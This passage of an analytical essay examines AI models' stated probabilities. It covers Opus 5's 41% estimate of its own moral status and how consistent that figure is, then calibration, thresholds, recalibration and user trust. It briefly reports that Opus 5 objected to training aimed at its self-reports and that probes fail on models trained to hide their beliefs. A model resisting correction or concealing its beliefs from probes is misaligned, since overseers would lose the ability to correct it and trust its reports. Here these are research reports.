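The evidence on Opus 5 is more mixed. Anthropic ran about 25 interviews on each of 41 questions, varying the interviewer's style and persona. A judge model rated the consistency of Opus 5's positions at 7.56 out of 10, where 8 means essentially the same position each time. Anthropic also prompted some interviewers to lead the model towards positive answers and others towards negative ones. This changed Opus 5's rating of its own circumstances by an average of 0.58 points on a seven-point scale, one of the smallest effects among the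 models compared. That figure concerns how positively the model described its situation, so it doesn't show that the 41% would stay the same under similar pressure. An average of 41% could come from interviews that all produced about 40%, or from a mixture of 10% and 70%.

The three longer interviews suggest that the stated probability can change. The model had internal documents, technical papers and a draft of its own system card, and its figures of 15–35% were mostly below the earlier average. Anthropic suggests that the model may have anchored on Mythos 5's answers, which it had seen in that model's card, much as people in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment were influenced by a number from a wheel of fortune. Mowshowitz describes supplying this material as stacking the deck. But the documents also contained information about how Anthropic had built the model, so a change of opinion could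 have been reasonable. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving different copies of the model the same documents with only Mythos 5's figure changed, say to 5% in some and 60% in others. Any difference between the copies' answers would be due to the figure.

Validity is harder to establish, partly because the stated probability could measure either of two different things. One is the model's credence that it is conscious, if it has such a credence. Researchers could investigate this with the methods they use for other stated probabilities, such as altering activations or checking whether related answers agree. They could also tell the model something false about a feature of its design that matters to a theory of consciousness, and see whether the stated probability moves in the direction the theory implies, since a recited figure would probably stay the same.

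The other possibility is that the number depends on whether the model is conscious. Nobody can test this by switching consciousness on and off and checking whether the number changes, and no outcome will ever show whether the number was accurate. The number could accurately report the model's credence without providing any new evidence about its consciousness. If a model settled on 20% after reading philosophers' views on machine consciousness, its number would deserve about as much weight as a careful summary of those views.

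### How training text could fix the figure

If there is no outcome to score a probability against, a proper scoring rule can't be used to train it, so the number must have another source. Training a model to give well-calibrated forecasts might also shape its answers to questions about itself, though nobody could check whether those answers were well calibrated. Other influences are more direct and easier to identify.

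Developers have trained models in what to say about whether they are conscious. In 2024 Anthropic wrote that it had previously trained models to say they weren't sentient, but that it now used character training to teach them that such questions were hard and uncertain. Its instructions to Claude 3.7 Sonnet likewise presented the model's consciousness as an open question on which the model shouldn't claim certainty either way. A model taught to treat a question as open will tend to avoid 0% and 100%, and any answer from 15% to 41% would be consistent with that training.

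Anthropic has found evidence that training text influences Mythos Preview's hedges. It used influence functions, which estimate how much each training text contributed to a given output. The texts they identified were often about Claude's character and its uncertainty about consciousness. Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 3*, similarly argues that Opus 4.7 answered questions about its welfare as if it had been trained in how to answer them.

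Earlier models' answers may also influence the number. Anthropic trained Opus 5 partly on text from the public internet and partly on text generated by other models, with a knowledge cutoff of May 2026. By then Opus 4.6's figure of 15–20% was public. Suppose one model gives a figure of 20%, newspapers report it, and the next model is trained on those reports and also gives 20%. The second figure would add no independent support, just as two newspapers that copy the same press release don't confirm each other. Opus 5's average was 41%, so it evidently didn't just copy the earlier figure. Still, agreement between successive models shouldn't persuade anyone that they have all detected the same thing.

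Even training aimed at something else can change what a model says about itself. Anthropic interviewed versions of Opus 5 at regular intervals during its later training. The model's view on whether it had been right to create Claude shifted from approval towards disapproval and then partly back. Anthropic hadn't aimed for this, and noticed that such shifts accompanied broader changes in the model's tone. An opinion that changes with tone may reflect manner more than judgement, though people's opinions also change with their temperament.

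Of Opus 5's responses, 96.9% included a warning that its limited ability to introspect made its reports unreliable, and 74.1% included a warning that it might be answering positively only because of its training. Anthropic considers the worry valid but doesn't treat the warnings as evidence that training has distorted the reports, because training data may contain more discussion of this risk than it used to. Training text could explain both the warnings and the 41%, whether or not they are true.

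### Reasons to keep asking

Anthropic keeps asking anyway, mainly because of the harm a mistake could do. Treating a being that matters as a mere tool would be a serious wrong, and giving moral consideration to something that can't benefit from it could also be harmful. If there is a real possibility that models have interests, asking about them is a precaution that takes little effort. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic also describes earnest interviews as a way to foster good-faith cooperation with its models.

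The answers can also be informative without measuring consciousness. The number comes with reasons, which people can assess on their merits. One of these, the argument that moral status might not require experience, is worth considering whoever makes it. Changes in the number between versions can also alert developers to side effects of training, as the interviews during Opus 5's training did.

A model's stated probability can be informative only if developers avoid training the model to give a particular figure. If Anthropic rewarded Opus 5 for saying 20%, that answer would show only that the training had worked. Opus 5 said it would object to training aimed at its self-reports. The objection is good advice about measurement whether or not it expresses a real preference.

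One could object that publishing the numbers does more harm than good, because readers will take "41%" for a test result. The table of different models and methods partly addresses this, because readers who see estimates from 5% to 41% will find it hard to believe that any one of them is precise.

### Ranges for what nobody knows

People's probabilities for some questions are no easier to check. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites a study in which two groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe. The sceptical group estimated 0.001 and the concerned group 0.25, which is 250 times as high. There is no record of past cases to compare these with. If the century passes without such a catastrophe, that single outcome will favour the sceptics' figure, but it won't show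 that 0.25 was unreasonable given what people knew in 2026.

Lohn thinks part of the disagreement may come from asking for one number when two would be better. In Lohn's example, only three sides of a six-sided die are visible, one with a star and two blank. At least one side in six has a star, so Lohn puts the *belief* in a star, the strength of the evidence for it, at 1/6. At least two sides don't have one, which leaves 4/6 as the *plausibility* of a star, meaning whatever the evidence hasn't ruled out. Someone asked for a probability might say 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 represents ignorance about the hidden sides.

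The same information can be written as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that the event will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). For the die, they are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Belief is C, plausibility is 1 − N, and Lohn's probability is C / (C + N). The concerned group's 0.25 could stand for very different states of evidence.

| Certain it will happen | Certain it won't | Ignorance | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
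|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.25 |

The first row describes someone with plenty of evidence, most of it reassuring, while the second describes someone who knows almost nothing. A government might prepare for a one-in-four risk in the first case and pay for research in the second.

The belief in a star (1/6) and the belief in no star (2/6) add up to only 1/2. De Finetti would have objected that this allows a Dutch book, but a belief needn't be a price for both buying and selling. Someone could buy a ticket on the star at up to 17 cents on the dollar, sell one only at 67 cents or more, and refuse to trade in between. This gap comes from missing evidence, whereas Nora's buying and selling prices for rain differed because she disliked risk. Lohn cautions that the two numbers don't always work as limits on a probability,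 particularly after an analyst combines conflicting sources.

Lohn suggests multiplying an expert's certainties by the expert's reliability and counting the rest as ignorance. Applied to Opus 5, this makes the 41% look much less like a finding. If the 41% means 0.41 for moral patienthood and 0.59 against, and the model is 10% reliable on the subject, the numbers become 0.041 for, 0.059 against and 0.9 for ignorance. Belief in moral patienthood is then about 4% and its plausibility about 94%. Unreliable testimony leaves the question open, so distrusting the model's 41% is no reason to replace it with 0%.

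The 10% in this calculation is itself a guess. Asking the model directly for a belief and a plausibility wouldn't avoid the difficulty, because the model could produce both numbers as readily as it produced the 41%, and the same training texts could have shaped them.

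## What can a stated probability be used for?

Nobody can score a model's 41% probability that it has moral status, but most stated probabilities are about things people eventually find out, such as whether a diagnosis was right or a share price rose. How reliable those probabilities need to be depends on their use. An editor deciding which of 100 answers to check first can work with much less reliable probabilities than a hospital that wants a model to report scans without a radiologist.

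| Use | What the number must do | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing which answers to review first | Be higher for right answers than for wrong ones | AUROC on marked answers |
| Acting only above a threshold | Match the share of right answers near and above the threshold, on the same kind of case | Error rate among accepted answers, on new marked cases |
| Combining several forecasts | Add information, with errors that the other forecasts don't share | Correlation between forecasters' errors on past questions |
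| Explaining a decision | Help to cause the decision, or share a cause with it | Change the number, or the internal signal behind it, and see whether the decision changes |
| Judging whether a model is honest | Depend on what the model internally treats as likely | Compare the number with internal signals, with and without pressure to misreport |
| Producing varied output | Serve as workable weights | Variety and quality of the output |

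### Ranking answers for review

A stated probability can be inaccurate and still rank answers well by how likely they are to be correct. The small Gemma model that Cacioli trained almost always stated 5% or 95%, and both figures were far too extreme. But 78 of every 100 answers it rated at 5% were wrong, compared with 23 of every 100 among the rest, so a reviewer could find mistakes faster by starting with the 5% answers.

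Many small models' stated probabilities don't help even with choosing which answers to check first. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, tested 11 models with up to 14 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, which covers school science, and TruthfulQA, where common misconceptions point to wrong answers. The AUROC of stated confidence ranged from 0.47 to 0.66. Gemma 3 12B got 89.2% of the science questions right, but its AUROC on them was 0.509, so checking its least confident answers first would find errors barely faster than checking in random order.

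*Out of the Black Box* (Chen, Didisheim and Somoza, 2026) compared GPT-4o's stated confidence with its token probability for the same predictions about share prices. The researchers gave the model overnight news about individual companies. It had to write A if the news was good for the share price or B if it was bad, followed by a confidence between 0 and 1. A simulated portfolio bought the stocks whose news the model rated good and bet against those whose news it rated bad, for one trading day. The researchers also ran the strategy using only news with confidence above a cut-off, which they reset each month based on the previous three months' results. All the news was published after GPT-4o's training data ended.

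| News used | Average yearly excess return | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All | 39.6% | 4.24 |
| High token probability | 49.6% | 5.15 |
| High stated confidence | 40.8% | 3.71 |

The Sharpe ratio is the average return above that of a safe investment, divided by how much the return varies. Selecting news by token probability clearly improved the ratio. Selecting by stated confidence lowered it, but the drop was small enough to be due to chance. Daily trading is expensive, so a real investor would have kept less of these returns.

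The two kinds of confidence give broadly similar rankings of the news, with a rank correlation of 0.74. But GPT-4o stated exactly 0.8 in more than 35% of cases, so its stated confidence can't help anyone choose among those cases.

Having a model check its own answer in a second step can improve the ranking of its answers by confidence. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested this with Qwen-7B, measuring the error rate when the model answers only the 80% of questions on which its confidence is highest. On ARC-Challenge, the error rate was 27.1% with the self-check and 36.9% with the average token probability. On TruthfulQA, the improvement was smaller, from 44.4% to 39.5%, and a different way of combining the token probabilities gave 37.5%.

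### Acting above a threshold

Now consider a program that acts on a model's answer if the answer is likely enough to be right. A right action gains 1 point, a wrong one costs 4, and doing nothing scores 0. If the answer has probability p of being right, the average gain from acting is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 4 = 5p − 4

The expected gain from acting on an answer is positive when the probability that the answer is right is above 80%. At a stated 90%, the expected gain is 0.5 points per action. If answers stated at 90% are right only 70% of the time, the program loses an average of 0.5 points per action.

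Errors elsewhere on the scale may do no harm. If answers given a 40% probability are right 60% of the time, both figures are below the threshold, so the program is still correct not to act on them. An average calibration error can therefore be misleading, because it includes levels at which the program never acts and can hide a large error just above the threshold.

The threshold rises if the program can ask for a human check instead of acting alone. A check that deducts 0.3 points and always finds the right answer is worth 0.7 points, so the program should act alone only when 5p − 4 exceeds 0.7, which happens when p is above 94%.

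*Answer or Defer?* (Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether stated confidence could be used to decide which brain scans a model reports alone and which go to a clinician. Eight openly released models judged whether each of 3,888 images showed a tumour or gross abnormality. Of these, 1,206 came from patients treated for glioma, a type of brain tumour, and the rest from healthy volunteers. For the patients' images, the researchers tried every possible confidence threshold, already knowing the correct answers. No threshold for any model selected a set of answers with an error rate of 5% or less. With a limit of 10%, Gemma 4 12B could report 24.4% of these images alone, and no other model could report more than 2.5%.

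Some of those errors may have been reasonable answers, because specialists had outlined the tumours using several kinds of scan, and the single image the model saw may not have shown what they outlined. But the result at 5% was the same when the researchers retested four models using only images of large lesions and images well away from any lesion.

Gemma's confidence depended mostly on which answer it gave. It averaged 97% for "tumour" answers and about 90% for "no tumour" answers, whether or not they were right. A threshold between the two therefore just accepts the "tumour" answers. Among the glioma patients, where 70% of the images showed a lesion, 17% of those answers were wrong. In a group where only 10% did, 81% would be wrong, because out of 1,000 images the model would correctly flag 62 of the 100 with lesions and wrongly flag 268 of the other 900.

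A threshold can also look safe by luck. A model with a true error rate of 14% will get 20 answers in a row right about 5% of the time, so 20 correct answers are weak evidence of an error rate below 10%. Shen allowed for this by calculating how high the true error rate could plausibly be, given the model's results on 200 marked questions. Only three of the 22 combinations of model and question set passed with an error limit of 20%, and none passed with a limit of 10%. Some failed because so few questions were marked. Qwen2.5 14B, for example, had an error rate of only 8.1% on new science questions, but 200 marked questions were too few to establish that its true rate was below 10%.

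In *Adapt or Calibrate?*, Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026) applied a similar test to five models answering questions about medical images and pooled the results. With a limit of 20%, no answers qualified on any of three datasets when the test used the models' ratings of their own answers. When it used the best token-probability measures, 11.5% of answers qualified on one dataset and 7.1% on another.

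### Recalibrating on past outcomes

Overconfidence matters less if users can correct for it. The simplest way is to take past answers marked right or wrong, find the share that were right at each level of stated confidence, and use that share in place of the stated figure. If answers given at 90% confidence were right 70% of the time, the user treats the next 90% as 70%.

When there are too few past answers at each level, Platt scaling fits one smooth curve to all of them:

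log odds of being right = a × log odds of the stated probability + b

A computer chooses the a and b that best fit the past answers. For example, with a = 0.5 and b = −0.25, the corrections and the average gains from acting are as follows.

| Stated | Corrected | Average gain from acting |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 49% | −1.56 |
| 90% | 70% | −0.50 |
| 95% | 77% | −0.14 |
| 99% | 89% | +0.43 |

The program should now act only at a stated 96% or more, the level at which the corrected probability reaches 80%.

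Isotonic regression, another common method, fits a series of steps that never go down. The choice between methods often matters little. For models that revise computer code, *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) reports that replacing Platt scaling with isotonic regression or simple bins changed the calibration error by 0.01 to 0.03. But isotonic regression discards detail. In Shen's tests, it merged an average of 20 confidence levels into about five, which leaves fewer places to put a threshold.

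Recalibration can greatly reduce calibration error without making the probabilities any better at separating right answers from wrong ones. On the science questions, Platt scaling cut Gemma 3 1B's calibration error from 0.687 to 0.030. But the model was right only 25.5% of the time, close to guessing, and its AUROC was 0.516, also close to chance. The correction could do little more than replace many high probabilities with ones near 25%, and it left the answers ranked in the same order.

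Recalibration is still worth doing. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, Byun (2026) found that overconfidence about medical images persisted in models with 2 to 38 billion parameters and under several styles of prompt, and recommends recalibration as standard practice. Recalibration is also useful for a system that sends each question to whichever of two models is more confident. If one model is right 60% of the time when it states 80%, and the other is right 75% of the time when it states 70%, choosing the higher stated figure picks the answer less likely to be right. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) recalibrates token probabilities, rather than stated ones, to make different models' confidence comparable.

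### When the task, the prompt or the model changes

A correction learned from past answers works only when the new cases are a similar mix. For example, a model might write 90% after every answer but be right on 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones. If the past questions were half easy and half hard, the correction turns 90% into 70%. If the new questions are all hard, the right figure is 50%, and a program that acts on the model's answers loses an average of 1.5 points each time.

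Shen chose confidence thresholds on the science questions and applied them to TruthfulQA. The thresholds should have kept errors below 20%, but all five models exceeded that limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B still answered 96% of the questions and got about half of its answers wrong. Recalibrating separately for each set of questions reduced Gemma 3 12B's excess from 12.6 points to 0.9, but the model then answered only 35% of the questions. Llama's excess stayed near 30 points because its confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones, and no correction could change that.

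Corrections to token probabilities have the same weakness. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found that a correction learned on one set of mathematics questions might work on a second set, while one learned on the second failed on the first. Unmarked questions from the new task don't easily replace marked ones. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) tested a correction that uses unmarked questions, and in one transfer between sets of mathematics problems, increasing their number from 100 to 1,000 made almost no difference.

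Changing the prompt can be just as harmful. On one hard test, GPT-4.1 lost most of its overconfidence when researchers asked for a probability for every option, so a correction fitted to the old prompt would push the new figures too low. An earlier version of the finance study, *Out of the (Black)Box* (Chen, Didisheim and Somoza, 2025), reports that reversing the confidence scale, so that 0 meant certain, badly disrupted the stated figures but hardly affected the token probabilities. But some changes are harmless. When Shen reworded the prompt for three models, accuracy changed by at most four percentage points and the models stayed about as overconfident as before.

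Replacing the model also requires a new correction, even if the new model is better. On TruthfulQA, accuracy in the Qwen2.5 family rose from 22% for the smallest model to 79% for the largest, while every model's median stated confidence stayed between 80% and 100%. A correction fitted to a small model would therefore greatly understate a large model's accuracy. The remedy is to keep marking a sample of new answers and to refit the correction whenever the model, the prompt or the kind of case changes.

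### Combining forecasts

Averaging several forecasts cancels some of their errors, but only those they don't share. If each of n forecasts has errors with standard deviation σ, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, the error of their average has standard deviation

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If forecasts are typically off by 20 percentage points and their errors are independent, the average of five is typically off by 9 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, the average of five is typically off by 16.5 points, and averaging 100 forecasts would reduce that only to 15.5.

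Averaging repeated runs of one model, as researchers did with GPT-5.1's forecasts, mainly removes the random variation between runs, because all the runs share the mistakes that come from the model's training. Averaging different models helps more, but they learn from much of the same text and often make the same mistakes. If the models copy a market price from their prompts, they also copy its errors, and their average stays close to that price.

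Khanmohammadi and colleagues' test shows the risk of ignoring shared errors. Their five models answered the same medical questions, so about 1,000 questions produced about 5,000 answers. Treating those answers as independent evidence made it seem that accepting 26.9% of them, based on a trained probe's confidence, would keep the error rate within the 20% limit. On new questions, the error rate was 20.9%. Counting each question only once reduced the accepted share to 6.0%, with an error rate of 9.1%. A user can make the same mistake by treating five models that all state 90% as five separate confirmations.

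### How users respond to confidence

Human readers judge an answer by more than its stated confidence, and they don't apply a fixed threshold. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. With the models' ordinary explanations, people could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates had an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' token-based confidence, which participants didn't see.

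In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write long and short explanations that began with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". People's trust rose with the confidence of the wording and the length of the explanation, though longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers analysed only the cases in which the wording matched the token-based confidence, people's estimates were noticeably better on both calibration and discrimination.

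The participants responded to wording that the researchers had specified, so they would presumably respond just as readily to a model whose "I am sure" is only a habit of phrasing. Participants also chose their own answers to the multiple-choice questions, and matching the wording to the model's confidence didn't make those answers more accurate, even though it improved their estimates. Most of them knew little about the subjects. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the answers they rejected were right 39% of the time.

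Numbers are less ambiguous than words. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which people took "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%. But it warns that a number can suggest more precision than it has, especially when it comes from a machine. Listeners usually take a round figure such as 50% as approximate, while 52% sounds exact. An interface could avoid some of this false precision by reporting the model's track record instead of the model's own figure, for instance "about 70% of answers like this one have been right".

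Referring doubtful cases to a person works only if the referral doesn't make that person's judgement worse. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), a paper on confidence in medical AI, cites a 2025 study by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians who learned that a model had abstained missed more diagnoses and treatments than clinicians working with no model. In the threshold example, a human check was worth 0.7 points because it always found the right answer. If learning that a model has abstained makes clinicians miss more, the check is worth less, and testing the model alone won't reveal the loss.

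### Explaining decisions and judging honesty

A bank that asks a model whether to refuse a loan may want to record the model's "85% chance of default" as the reason for the refusal. That would be accurate only if the figure, or whatever the figure was based on, influenced the recommendation. If the model writes its recommendation first, the recommendation can influence the figure instead.

Chen and colleagues found such an influence in their news experiment. They chose 500 news items on which GPT-4o's token probabilities were close to evenly split between A and B, and asked about each one 100 times. The random draw determined whether the model wrote A or B. Its stated confidence for the same item was on average 0.034 higher after A than after B, about a third of the figure's usual spread. The gap also appeared on items where the token probabilities slightly favoured B. Since A always meant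 good news, the model may have been favouring either the letter or the optimistic answer. In both cases, part of the stated confidence depended on which answer was randomly drawn, not on the news item.

An engineer can avoid this problem by having the model state only a probability and leaving the decision to a program. Shen's system works this way. In one case, Qwen2.5 14B gave a wrong answer to a legal question about domestic violence, with a stated confidence of 90%. The correction lowered this to 69.6%, just below the threshold of 70.2%, so the program referred the question to a person. The stated figure truly explains the referral because the program used it. It doesn't explain why the model wrote 90%, and a customer who asks why a loan looked risky would also need to know why the model stated the figure it did.

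Calibration doesn't show whether a model's stated probabilities are honest, since an honest model can make mistakes that leave it badly calibrated, and a model can be well calibrated by imitation. Showing that a model misreported its confidence requires evidence that something inside it pointed to a different figure. Steering experiments can provide such evidence in a few open models, but probes have performed poorly on models trained to hide what they believe.

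### Weights for varied output

Some uses of a stated probability don't require it to reflect what the model believes. A chatbot asked five times for a joke about coffee may tell the same one each time. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposes asking for five jokes "with their corresponding probabilities" instead. The model might list a latte pun at 0.18 and an espresso pun at 0.12, and a program can use these numbers as weights to pick one. The method needs only the model's text, so it works on closed models. In creative writing, it produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as asking directly.

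According to *Verbalized Sampling*, chatbots repeat themselves partly because human raters prefer typical text. In 6,874 pairs of replies that raters had judged equally correct, they tended to give the more predictable reply a higher overall score. When many replies are equally good, training on such ratings strongly favors the most typical ones. In the paper's model, the training raises each reply's original probability to a power greater than 1 and then rescales. With a power of 5, two jokes that started at 60% and 40% end up at 88% and 12%. If the user instead asks for a whole list of replies with probabilities, the most typical response is a varied list.

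The latte pun's 0.18 can't be overconfident, because it isn't a forecast. The only test is whether the output is varied and good, and the probabilities may not contribute to that. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with asking for all the answers in one list, without probabilities, and found that the method did about as well or slightly worse. When GPT-4o gave up to 100 answers to simple questions, the plain list covered 92.8% of the possible answers and the list with probabilities covered 87.2%.

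Stated probabilities matter more when the output has to follow a particular distribution. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-4o chose A in all 200 calls when asked to choose A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. When asked to describe the distribution in a single reply, it correctly gave 70% and 30%. An ordinary random-number generator can then use those probabilities to choose between A and B.

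They also used GPT-4o to predict how Americans had answered 100 opinion-poll questions. In one method, they had the model play 100 people of different ages, incomes and parties, and counted the answers. On average, 46% of the simulated answers would have had to change to match the real poll. When they instead asked the model once for the percentage of people choosing each option, the figure fell to 22%. These stated percentages are again estimates, because their error can be measured against the poll.

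### The case for using an assigned number

The best argument for using a stated probability, even one that may be only an assignment, is that it takes almost no extra computation, because the model writes it in the same reply as the answer. In Shen's tests, which ran on a laptop, a reply with an answer and a confidence figure took between 0.14 and 2.55 seconds on average. Measuring sampling agreement over ten runs takes about ten times as much computation, and a probe needs access to the model's network and many marked answers. Some closed models don't reveal token probabilities, so the stated figure may be the only confidence signal in a single reply. Brier scores on new questions show that this figure is often informative for the strongest current models. Someone deciding which ten of 100 summaries to reread loses little by starting with those that have the lowest figures, however the model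 produced them.

The argument weakens as mistakes become more serious, because the stated probability no longer saves work. A user who needs errors below 5% must mark hundreds of answers to find out whether any threshold achieves that, and must mark more whenever the cases change. The user can also use those answers to check whether a different signal works better. In the finance experiment, the token probabilities came with the same replies and were clearly more useful.

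Marked answers can also show whether the stated probability adds anything to the answer. In the brain-scan test with a 20% error limit, the best confidence threshold for Gemma 4 12B accepted 48.3% of the patients' images. Accepting every "tumour" answer, whatever its stated confidence, met the same limit and accepted 51.9%.
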